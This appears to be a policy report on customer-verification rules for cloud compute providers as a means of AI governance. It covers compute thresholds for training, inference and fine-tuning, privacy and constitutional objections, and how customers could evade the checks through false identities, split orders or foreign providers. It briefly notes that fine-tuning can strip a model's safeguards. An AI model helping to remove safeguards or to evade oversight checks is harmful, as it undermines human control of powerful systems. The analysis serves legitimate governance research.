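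It matters a lot to a provider whether a customer uses extra compute to answer a few questions or to answer everyone's. A model with a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) needs about 2 × 10^12 operations for each token (a word or part of a word), so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^15. Using 10,000 times as much compute on one hard question takes 2 × 10^19 operations, which is 14 hours on a single H100 at 40 percent utilisation, or $28 at $2 per chip-hour. Even if the chip were ten times less efficient at this work, the bill would be under $300, which no volume trigger would catch. A company that did the same for 10 million questions a day would need about 5.8 million H100s, more than Google's estimated fleet at the end of 2025.

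A trigger based on inference volume therefore catches wide deployment but misses the few very hard questions that might worry a government most. Ord considers lowering the training threshold to perhaps 10^24 operations for models that have learned to benefit from long thinking, but he concedes that this would be more complicated and leave fewer clear lines. A cloud provider would find the lower threshold especially hard to apply because it can't see what its customer's model has learned.

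Using more compute at inference also has a safety advantage. If each answer takes 100 times the compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of a new model, so the model can do less on its first day. Ord adds that openly released models become less attractive when users have to pay for the extra compute.

The number of agents could still be very large. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running frontier models at once, or billions running efficient open models.

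### Fine-tuning an openly released model

Adapting a model can take very little compute. DeepSeek used roughly 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 and counted only about 5,000 of them, or 0.18 percent, as post-training, the stage that turned the raw model into a usable assistant. At $2 per chip-hour, post-training cost about $10,000.

DeepSeek released the raw model openly, so another company could download it and run a job of the same size. With 64 rented chips, the job would take just over three days. If operations are proportional to chip-hours, it would use about 5 × 10^21 operations, or one twenty-thousandth of 10^26. It would also use less than a tenth of the chips that a restricted company can use under the remote access rule before anyone needs a licence.

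Fine-tuning takes little compute because the compute needed depends on the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data, and fine-tuning can train the whole model on very little data. Reinforcement learning can take much more, since the model has to generate the attempts it learns from.

A small fine-tuning job probably won't turn a weak model into a frontier one. It mostly redirects abilities the model already has, but that may be enough for misuse. Ansari warns that fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in safeguards, although outside controls, such as suspending an account, may still work. Openly released models are also fairly strong before any fine-tuning. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best one was only six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities.

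To cover fine-tuning, a government could lower the compute threshold, but it would then have to investigate customers who spend $10,000, including many university groups and small companies. Alternatively, it could add the compute used to train the original model to the fine-tuner's total. A student who spent an afternoon adjusting a model trained with 10^26 operations would then count as a frontier developer, and the cloud provider would have to know which model the student had downloaded. Neither approach seems workable. A light identity check would at least leave a name on file if someone later traced a harmful model to rented chips.

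### Four ways to extend the checks

The table shows how four possible rules would treat three hypothetical customers. A retailer rents 10,000 H100s, mostly to recommend products and partly to run a chatbot. A start-up rents 2,000 to run an openly released model for paying clients. A university group rents 64 for a few days to fine-tune a model.

| Rule | Retailer | Start-up | University group |
|---|---|---|---|
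| Count all AI compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations a year | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Set a separate inference threshold, at 1,000 H100s running general-purpose models | Covered only if its chatbot is that large | Covered | Not covered |
| Check companies that host open models, and their heaviest clients | Not covered for its own use | Covered as a host | Covered only if it uses a host |
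| Leave inference to companies that sell model access | Covered only if it buys access | Must check its own clients | Covered only if it buys access |

**Counting all compute** is the easiest rule for a provider because it doesn't have to work out what the chips are doing. The retailer is covered because its 10,000 H100s would reach the threshold within a year. The remote access rule similarly limits computing capacity whether the customer trains or runs models, but the Bureau of Industry and Security then had to exempt recommender systems. A domestic rule would probably need the same exemption, so the provider would have to ask how the customer uses the chips after all.

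A separate inference threshold could be based on the number of chips or the number of model copies. The number of copies is more relevant because it determines how much work a model can do at once, but a provider sees only the chips. Epoch AI's estimate of how many frontier agents the same memory could support varies by a factor of five, so a provider could hardly tell how many its customer was running. The customer would have to report the number.

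Chips are easier to count, and Heim and colleagues think providers can probably detect large-scale inference. Distinguishing a retailer's chatbot from its recommender system would be harder. A threshold of 1,000 H100s would mainly extend verification to AI start-ups with a successful product, each spending about $17.5 million a year on chips. Few academic groups run that much inference.

Under a rule for hosts, the cloud provider would identify the start-up, and the start-up would identify clients that sent unusually many requests or uploaded data for fine-tuning. This is the only one of the four rules that deals directly with adapting open models. It would also burden academics most, because many of them use open models. But a customer can avoid it by renting bare chips and downloading the model, as the university group does. Heim and colleagues don't count such hosts as compute providers,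 but note that the same duties could help if a government wanted to regulate the hosts.

Companies that sell model access already do some of this work. Ansari examined documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four identify account holders and keep request logs, which OpenAI normally retains for 30 days. The companies also limit how fast a client can send requests. These practices fall short of full customer verification, though Anthropic collects identity documents in some circumstances.

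Ansari classes 15 of 20 such measures as deployable, which means only that some company sells the underlying technology. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are Ansari's own, but a second person who rated seven agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two.

If sellers of inference verify its users, a company that only rents out chips has no extra customers to check. But some cloud providers also sell access to models. Epoch AI notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft host models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and that the developer may not control the chips that run them. In those cases the cloud company deals with the user, so it seems the right one to do the checking.

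### Would the checks still affect few customers?

Egan and Heim said that a scheme covering training would affect few customers. Nobody appears to have published a count for a wider scheme, but one could estimate a rough maximum.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so the world total was about 11 to 17 million. The five leading developers used 6.1 million of these, leaving about 5 to 11 million for everyone else. A customer needs about 9,300 H100s running all year at 34 percent utilisation to reach 10^26 operations. If customers of that size used all the remaining compute, there would be about 600 to 1,200 of them.

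The true number must be well below that, because Amazon, Microsoft and others use some of the chips themselves and many customers are much smaller or larger. The world has added chips since then, but counting all compute at this level would still probably bring in hundreds of customers, not tens of thousands. If a full check costs $100,000, which is a guess, checking 1,200 customers would cost $120 million.

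The estimate is very sensitive to the threshold. If the trigger were 758 H100s, the same as the remote access limit, the maximum would be about 7,000 to 14,000 customers and the cost could reach $1.4 billion. A trigger low enough to catch cheap fine-tuning would cover so many people that full checks would make no sense. The scheme can include inference and still cover few customers, but only if the threshold stays high and the scheme doesn't try to catch fine-tuning by the amount of compute used.

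### Is it worth covering inference?

The best reason to cover large deployments is that someone may have to stop one quickly, and officials would first want to know who operates the model and which hospitals or banks depend on it. Heim and colleagues also worry that a hacker could shut down a widely used model, causing dozens of critical services to fail. A provider can prepare for an emergency shutdown or an attack only if it knows which customers run such systems.

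A company with 40,000 chips serving users could also move some of them to training without placing a new order. A provider that has already verified the company doesn't have to notice the switch and start an investigation that day. Earlier verification becomes more useful if training and inference grow harder to tell apart. Ord points out that inference is easier to spread over many locations than training, so a government that watches only the biggest data centers may miss it.

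However, inference volume is a poor indicator of danger. A translation service may use 10,000 chips harmlessly for years, while someone with a stolen model needs only a few dozen to do serious damage. Inference volume often measures only a model's popularity, whereas training compute is a guide, though an imperfect one, to its capabilities. Ord similarly objects that existing thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how people used them. Emergency shut-off doesn't fully answer this objection, because the copy that officials most need to stop may use far too little compute to trigger a check.

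On balance, very large inference customers seem worth including, mainly because checking them adds so little work. A provider that starts checks when a customer rents 15,000 chips, to catch training runs early, will check most of them anyway. It could ask them for their name, their owners and a phone number that an engineer answers at night, and ask about funding only when they want to train a model.

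## Is it surveillance?

A reporting duty on compute providers would give a government records about customers it doesn't suspect of anything. Civil-liberties groups and technology trade associations raised this objection when the Commerce Department asked for comments on its 2024 proposal. Much of their criticism concerns the breadth of that proposal, which covered every foreign cloud customer, but some of it also applies to a scheme limited to large AI developers.

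### What the critics fear

Sorting foreign customers from American ones would have meant checking Americans' identity documents too. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024) points out that foreign visitors can get American driver's licences, so a careful provider would ask for a passport, a green card or perhaps a birth certificate. Many providers would keep copies to show an auditor. CDT asks the Commerce Department to require providers to destroy the copies promptly, since a leak could endanger journalists and dissidents.

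The proposed rule, which was meant to curb hacking, would have required providers to record foreign customers' details and the date and time of every visit to their accounts. Providers would have had to keep these records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) warns that such collections attract both government demands and hackers.

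The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies and data centers, thought the definition of IaaS was loose enough to cover blogging platforms and online storage. It said the department shouldn't make everyone get "a license to use the Internet". Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) warned of a threat to free speech. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, doubted that the checks would work well enough to justify the harm to privacy and security.

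The objection is strongest for people who need to be anonymous. An exiled journalist, for example, might rent a cheap American server to anonymously publish a website that criticises her government. If the provider has to keep her identity details and a log of where she connects from, a breach could expose her. A capable hacker might still pass the same check with a stolen passport.

Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, warns that a reporting duty like the one in the 2024 proposal could push providers to look inside AI developers' encrypted files. That duty depended partly on whether a model could help with hacking or disinformation, which a provider can't learn from the customer's bill. The Center for Democracy & Technology adds that this description is so vague that almost any large model might meet it.

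### Four kinds of information

How much a scheme intrudes depends largely on which information it covers.

| Information | What it reveals | Which proposals reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity papers | Who the customer and its owners are, and where they live | The 2024 proposal, for all foreign users; Egan and Heim, in full only for large customers; the remote access rule, mainly for ownership |
| Billing totals | The size and timing of a project | Egan and Heim; Heim and colleagues; the remote access rule, as chip capacity |
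| Technical records of cluster use | Probably whether the customer is training or running a model | Heim and colleagues, for very large customers; perhaps the remote access rule's exemption for recommender systems |
| Code and data | The model, and any personal information in its training data | None as a routine check, though the 2024 proposal might have pushed providers towards it |

The table is ordered roughly from least to most revealing for a company like Anthropic, whose name is well known and whose code is valuable, but for the journalist, the identity documents reveal the most.

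Billing totals and technical records can also contain trade secrets. They might show a rival that a developer has just tripled its cluster, or that a long training run stopped after a week. That is a good reason to restrict who sees the records, but it concerns business confidentiality more than personal privacy.

Some proposals for monitoring through the chips themselves go further. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, recommend that software on the chips collect only limited information and no training data. But one example they give of this information is snapshots of the model's weights, which are among the things a developer most wants to protect.

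### Where Lu's constitutional arguments begin to apply

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. A search by a private company counts only if the company is acting for the government. In cases about online images of child sexual abuse, courts decided that Facebook and Microsoft weren't government agents because the companies had their own business reasons to look for the images. In a 2020 case about Google, an appeals court distinguished a duty to report images a company has found from a duty to search for them.

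Lu thinks the 2024 proposal would have passed this test, because providers had to report only training they knew about. A law that made them search customers' jobs for dangerous training would be harder to defend, since no provider is publicly known to do this for its own purposes.

The customer also needs a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu compares encrypting a file to locking it in an opaque container. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like translating a text, which the Fourth Amendment had never protected. The Supreme Court hasn't settled the question. Lu expects that chip-hours and payment records would get little protection in any case, because providers use them in the ordinary course of business.

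Workload classifiers could cause legal trouble if they flag a job that no employee examines, because officials who then open the customer's files may see more than the provider did. In cases about child sexual abuse images, two federal appeals courts have treated opening the files as a new search and two have not.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak. Courts usually let the government require businesses to disclose plain facts if this isn't too burdensome, so Lu expects a duty to report names and chip-hours to survive a challenge in court. A duty to judge whether a model could be used maliciously is more doubtful, because the provider would have to give an opinion.

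Lu's strongest claim under the First Amendment is that the government can't make providers write software to break their own encryption, since courts have treated some computer code as speech. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple help it get into a locked iPhone, but the FBI found another way in before the courts settled the question. Lu argues that a provider's encryption expresses its public commitment to privacy. This argument seems weaker than the Fourth Amendment one, because any company could then turn a product's design into protected speech by advertising it.

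Both arguments begin to matter at about the same point, when a rule depends on what a customer was making rather than how much compute the customer used.

### Bank records and phone locations

The Supreme Court has largely sided with the government on bank records. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), it rejected banks' challenge to federal rules requiring them to keep customer records and report large cash transactions. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), it held that a customer had no protected expectation of privacy in his checks and deposit slips, because he had revealed them to his bank. By the same reasoning, a cloud customer would have little constitutional protection for its name and chip-hours.

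In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators had obtained 127 days of a man's phone location records without a warrant. The Court held that they generally needed one, because such records reveal so much about a person's life and people can hardly avoid carrying phones, but it left the rule for bank records in place.

A company's order for 30,000 chips is much closer to a bank record, because the company chose to rent them and the total reveals almost nothing about anyone's private life. The journalist's connection log is more like the phone records, since IP addresses can show roughly where she was each day. But courts might not protect it, because several federal appeals courts have found no reasonable expectation of privacy in IP addresses. Her nationality could also count against her. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment didn't protect a foreigner's homes abroad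 from an American search, but it's less clear whether the amendment protects a foreigner's data on American servers.

### The statute against routine reports

A more immediate legal obstacle is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which forbids companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from giving customer records to the government without legal process, such as a subpoena. Narrow exceptions include emergencies and the customer's consent. In *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, Salgado and Litt (2024) point out that the 2024 proposal required providers to disclose customer records without legal process, within 15 days of learning about a foreign training run. Salgado once directed law-enforcement matters at Google, and Litt was the top lawyer for the US intelligence director.

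Some argue that a regulation based on general emergency powers can't override a later and more specific statute. If they are right, a duty to report every large order would also need an exception from Congress, even for orders from huge companies. It isn't clear whether a campus built for a single customer is a service "to the public", so the largest sites might fall outside the Act.

A government could partly avoid the problem by making the developer send the notice itself, so that the provider only checks the proof and tells the government nothing. The remote access rule mostly avoids it too, because data centers show their customer records to exporters, and the Act bans disclosure only to governments.

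### The advocates' replies

Advocates reply that large customers are companies, that providers already hold most of the data and that customers' content stays private. An article in Issues in Science and Technology makes versions of the last two points and adds that banks report suspicious activity without surveilling their customers' finances. That comparison is hard to accept, because banks have to watch for unusual transactions and aren't allowed to tell customers about a report. It shows only that Americans tolerate some financial surveillance.

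The point about companies is a good one for an order of 30,000 chips. The file would still contain the home addresses and identity numbers of some owners and directors, but they are a few people involved in a very large business. The point fails under a rule that covers every foreign cloud user, because many of those users are individuals like the journalist.

Providers already hold billing totals for customers of every size, and they probably know who signed the contract for a large order. But they know much less about who is behind a small account, so a rule broad enough to cover small accounts would make them collect identity information they don't have now. Sending information to a government is also a new use of it, even if the provider collected it years ago.

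Keeping content closed greatly benefits an AI company, whose secrets are in its code and data, but does very little for the journalist, who publishes her content for anyone to read.

All three replies therefore work fairly well for a scheme limited to very large customers and badly for the 2024 proposal. BSA, a software trade association, took a similar position in its comment. It accepted that customer checks could play an important role if they focused on the most capable models, and asked the department to handle the AI rules separately from the rules against hackers.

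### Could the checks spread?

A narrow scheme might expand, because once providers have the staff and software to check frontier developers, it costs less to check smaller customers too or to use the files for something else. The 2024 proposal already covered both hacking and AI in one regulation. The remote access rule of 2026 then made customer records part of export control, with a limit far below the size of a frontier cluster. The two measures show how readily governments find new uses for customer checks, although they have different legal bases and so aren't a single scheme that grew.

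Other groups may want access too. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition mentions that the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, argued that web hosting and domain registration counted as IaaS. The studios were presumably thinking about piracy. The Commerce Department said its definition included "proxy services". If that meant virtual private networks, people would have had to identify themselves to use a tool that protects their privacy.

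Existing law would prevent some kinds of expansion better than others. The Stored Communications Act blocks routine reports, but investigators can still get a customer's basic details with a subpoena or, in some national security cases, a letter. Investigators in an unrelated criminal case could therefore use a file that a provider created for AI safety. Pell and Salgado (2026) complain in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* that the Act even lets the government demand some of a user's content without a warrant.

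The Constitution gives more protection to encrypted content than to names. In *California Bankers*, Justice Lewis Powell voted to uphold the reporting rules but warned that a significant extension would raise difficult constitutional questions. The Court hasn't said how far such rules can extend. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition doubts that the emergency-powers law behind the 2024 proposal covers transactions only between Americans. If the coalition is right, an agency acting alone would be limited, but Congress could pass a broader law.

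None of these laws does much to stop a government from gradually lowering a compute threshold. The 2024 proposal would have let the Commerce Department use technical standards to define which AI models it covered, and the coalition feared those standards would not go through public comment. A better law would let an agency raise the threshold alone but require a vote in Congress to lower it. It would also limit what the government could use the records for and set a date for deleting them. Requiring a vote would slow the response if smaller training runs became dangerous, but that seems an acceptable tradeoff for keeping ordinary cloud users out of the scheme.

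### What confidential computing could prove

Confidential computing keeps even the cloud provider from reading data while a chip is processing it. The hardware can also sign a statement about which program it ran, and an outsider can check the signature without seeing the data. A developer might use this to prove to a regulator that it ran a required safety test or kept a training run below 10^26 operations, without handing over the model or the training data.

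In 2024 Heim and colleagues thought providers might be able to offer such proofs after further research and development. Since then, there appears to have been no public example of anyone using the technique to check a frontier training run. A regulator would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and make sure the developer wasn't doing other work on undisclosed chips. The technique would not help the journalist, because the provider would still have her name.

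## Would it work against those who want to avoid it?

Even people who accept the loss of privacy from customer checks may doubt that the checks would catch anyone dangerous. Sceptics argue that companies with something to hide would find a way round the checks, so the scheme would burden only the honest companies that hand over their documents.

### The sceptics' case

ITIF, a technology policy think tank, responded to the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). The proposal was mainly aimed at foreign hackers, and ITIF argued at length that such people are "not going to play by the rules" and would lie about who they were. Any check should therefore assume that the customers the government most wants to find will try hardest to defeat it.

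ITIF also expected some law-abiding foreign customers to move to providers outside the United States. It objected to compute thresholds too, because a malicious customer can stay just below one. If ITIF is right about all of this, the government could know less than before, because it would lose sight of some honest customers while malicious ones became harder to find.

The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), which advises the US president, had reached a similar view a few months earlier. The president had asked it how to stop foreign attackers from abusing American internet infrastructure. The draft of NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) concluded that making cloud firms verify all foreign customers would be "unlikely to decrease" the abuse. It added that rules aimed only at foreigners give foreign attackers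 a stronger reason to look American.

The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that NSTAC thought the checks would do "more harm than good" and could help Chinese cloud companies. In the draft, the "more harm than good" judgment comes from several of the experts who briefed the committee. Others disagreed, including some government officials who thought the checks would make threats easier to monitor.

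The committee's finding is based more on opinion than on data. NSTAC says that nobody showed it a rigorous study of the policy options, and one government official told it that there was no data on whether the checks would be useful. The industry also had a stake in the finding, which is a reason not to treat it as neutral, though that doesn't make it wrong. According to a meeting summary from NSTAC (2023), executives from Amazon and Broadcom co-chaired the subcommittee responsible for the study, and Amazon would have had to carry out the checks.

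### Hackers and frontier developers

Heim and colleagues cite NSTAC's criticism and reply that it concerns checks on every customer, whereas they want to check only those with frontier-scale workloads. This is a fair reply to much of the criticism, because hackers and frontier developers use the cloud very differently.

ITIF's main example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group that kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The group used valid accounts, so ITIF doubts that customer checks would have stopped it. But a hacker needs very little computing power, so the owner of a misused account may not notice. By contrast, running 38,000 H100s on another company's account would add about $1.8 million a day to that company's bill, at $2 per chip-hour.

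NSTAC also heard that the banking model suits cloud providers poorly because people expect to open a cloud account much faster than a bank account. The difference matters for a $20 server, but much less for an order that lawyers spend weeks negotiating. If providers verify all large customers, as seems best for other reasons, a foreign customer gains little by pretending to be American.

One of ITIF's objections, which applies at any scale, is that cloud firms generally can't see what a customer is doing. Banks can see the content of a transaction, which makes their reports of suspicious activity more useful. A cloud provider deceived about a customer's identity therefore has fewer chances than a bank to discover the mistake later.

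### What the advocates admit

Advocates of customer checks concede that there are at least five gaps, though they don't consider them all equally serious.

**False identity.** Egan and Heim think malicious customers will probably keep trying to hide who they are, even in countries where companies must report their owners. Because so few customers would cross the threshold, they suggest that government investigators look into some of those customers directly. Heim and colleagues warn that AI may make forgery easier, and note that websites were already offering AI-generated pictures of fake identity cards in 2024. They point out that this problem isn't specific to compute, but compute providers would still have to deal with it. Forged papers alone shouldn't be enough to place a $100 million order, because a provider can also visit the customer's office and call its investors.

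**Structuring.** Heim and colleagues expect customers to split their work to stay below the threshold, as bank customers did, and they want continuing research on how to detect this. They also argue that splitting the work would be hard. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would have to divide the next one among more than ten providers to stay below it at each, and few providers have that much capacity.

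This argument works for a model that needs ten times the threshold, but a developer whose model needs twice the threshold could split the training among only three providers and stay below it at each. The argument also gets weaker as more companies build large clusters. Having providers report to a single agency, which can add up the totals, would be more reliable than counting on a shortage of providers.

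**Providers outside the rules** worry the advocates more, because a malicious customer can rent in a country that doesn't require checks. In 2023 nobody knew how many data centers a worldwide scheme would have to cover. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, most of them owned by leading American companies. Only a minority had AI chips, and the exact number was unknown.

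Heim and colleagues suggest a "club" of countries that would get the most advanced chips only if they supervised their compute providers. They admit that this could hurt the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its partners lead in chips.

Customer verification can't cover a developer that uses its own compute, however careful the identity checks are. Heim and colleagues concede that a regulator may need to inspect such a company directly, which would in effect replace the customer check.

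**Falling compute needs** are the most serious gap in the long run. Governments can reduce the other four by spending more, cooperating or inspecting, but checks on large customers can't find someone who needs too little compute to be a large customer. Heim and colleagues accept that technical changes might make very large clusters unnecessary for frontier AI, and they ask for research into other ways to govern AI.

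### Coverage is a product

The sceptics and the advocates could make their disagreement more precise by estimating how many of the relevant actors a scheme would reach:

coverage = share who rent × share of those who use a covered provider × share of those whom the provider correctly identifies

If 70 percent of the actors rent compute, 80 percent of those renters use covered providers, and the providers correctly identify 90 percent of them, the scheme identifies about half of all the actors (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9). Perfect identification would raise that only to 56 percent, because the other 44 percent never use a provider that has to check them.

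The weakest factor differs between groups. The values in this table are invented, but their relative sizes follow from what is known about each group.

| Group and rule | Rent | Use a covered provider | Correctly identified | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms, rule for American clouds only | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 32% |
| Chinese firms, worldwide rule, no extra concealment | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 65% |
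| Chinese firms, worldwide rule, more concealment | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 36% |
| New US developers, present rules | 0.6 | 0 | 0.95 | 0% |
| New US developers, with a domestic rule | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 51% |

Chinese firms have a strong reason to rent compute, so before the remote access rule their choice of provider mattered most. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 interview, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle and Google, but Chinese firms also used data centers in countries where the US had less control. A rule that covered only American clouds would have missed many of those data centers.

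The remote access rule covers far more of these data centers, but it also gives Chinese firms a new reason to hide who owns them. Alibaba's subsidiary could openly name its parent in corporate records while the rental appeared lawful. If firms like it now conceal their ownership, identification becomes the weakest factor and coverage may hardly rise, as the third row shows. The largest groups would find it hard to hide that they are behind a contract worth billions of dollars, but smaller firms might manage it more easily.

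A new US developer usually has no reason to give a false name, so identification is the smallest problem. The largest at present is that no federal rule appears to require American providers to check such a customer. Without that requirement, the checkpoint would fail even if every new developer rented compute and gave its real name. With a domestic rule in place, the largest problem would be developers who don't rent, and their share could rise as developers grow and build their own clusters.

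As compute needs fall, coverage also depends on a fourth factor, the share of actors who need enough compute to cross the threshold. If that share is 80 percent, coverage in the first example drops from 50 to 40 percent.

An average can also hide low coverage of the developers who matter most, those who want to avoid the check. Suppose 90 of 100 developers are honest and 10 want to avoid it. If the three factors are 0.7, 0.9 and 1 for the honest developers, the scheme reaches about 57 of them. If they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 for the other 10, it reaches one. An advocate could then truthfully quote overall coverage of 58 percent, even though coverage is only 10 percent among those who want to avoid the check.

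### Three standards of success

Whether 58 percent or 10 percent is the right figure depends on what the scheme is for.

The most demanding standard is to catch every determined actor. ITIF uses this standard when it asks the government to explain how the checks would stop Chinese and other malicious attackers. The Vanguard USA quotes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as wanting restrictions that "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements", which also invites this standard. No customer check could meet it. The 1985 Bank of Boston penalty increased evasion as well as reporting, which suggests that bank checks don't meet it either. It would be the right standard only if a single missed customer could cause a catastrophe and no other safeguard existed.

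A more modest aim is to make avoidance slower and more expensive. Heim and colleagues point out that disguising a training run wastes computing power. Suppose the disguise makes the chips 30 percent less productive. A run of 10^26 operations that would have cost about $160 million and taken 90 days would then cost about $230 million, or take 129 days on the same chips if the provider lets it continue. A government could afford that, but a start-up might not be able to. A delay of some months may be useful for export control, where the aim is to stay ahead of a rival. It is less useful if the worry is that anyone at all will build a certain model.

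NSTAC concluded that universal checks would probably not reduce abuse at all, which challenges this second standard too. That is a much stronger claim than that some hackers would get through. It is plausible for hackers, who can switch to another server in minutes at almost no cost, but less plausible for a customer that needs tens of thousands of connected chips for three months.

Egan and Heim's hope for early warning mostly assumes a third standard, that the government should be able to see what honest developers are doing. By this standard, the scheme succeeds if officials learn that an unfamiliar company is about to train a very large model, even if every front company escapes detection. The sceptics' argument about liars is then mostly irrelevant, but their argument about honest customers leaving still matters, because the government can no longer see what those developers are doing.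 The risk of leaving seems small for an American start-up but larger for a European company that could use a local cloud instead of an American one.

Advocates sometimes move between these standards. They can reasonably defend a scheme as a source of information about honest companies, but they shouldn't then credit it with keeping chips from a foreign military. Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they treat a scheme's failure to stop spies as proof that it is useless for everything else.

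### What evidence there is

No one has evaluated the scheme that Egan and Heim proposed, because no government appears to have implemented one like it. The Commerce Department's broader 2024 proposal never took effect either, so the evidence has to come from banking and from the first weeks of the remote access rule.

Banks filed many more reports after the 1985 penalty, but the number of reports is a poor measure of success, since banks may file more because they notice more crime or because they fear another penalty. Egan and Heim don't give the share of money launderers that the checks catch, which is the most important figure to know before copying the system.

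NSTAC couldn't obtain any data or study that would let it compare banks with cloud providers. Some people from the financial sector told it that they thought their own customer checks were of limited use. NSTAC recommended further analysis before anyone applied the banks' system of suspicious-activity reports to cybersecurity. The impressions of a few people are weak evidence against the banking model, but advocates who cite banking as a precedent haven't offered much better evidence that it works.

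At the beginning of December 2026, it was too early to judge the remote access rule. The rule was about two weeks old, and the February deadline for existing arrangements had not yet passed. Holland & Knight advises companies to prepare for possible enforcement inquiries.

Oracle cancelled Tencent's lease, and several Chinese companies are moving part of their budgets to domestic chips. These changes suggest that pressure from Washington can affect large, well-known customers. They provide almost no evidence about whether a data center can recognise a customer that hides its identity, because Tencent's identity was already known.

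The number of licence applications also won't show whether verification works. If BIS receives only twenty a year instead of the hundred or so it expects, that could be because restricted companies have stopped renting or because data centers have failed to recognise them.

The identification factor is one of the guesses in the coverage calculation, but a government could measure it by paying testers to pose as front companies and place large orders. If providers caught 30 of 50 such orders, the government could estimate that they catch about 60 percent, give or take 14 percentage points. The testers would probably be less skilled than a foreign intelligence service, so the catch rate for the most capable customers would be lower. The test would cost little compared with the scheme itself.
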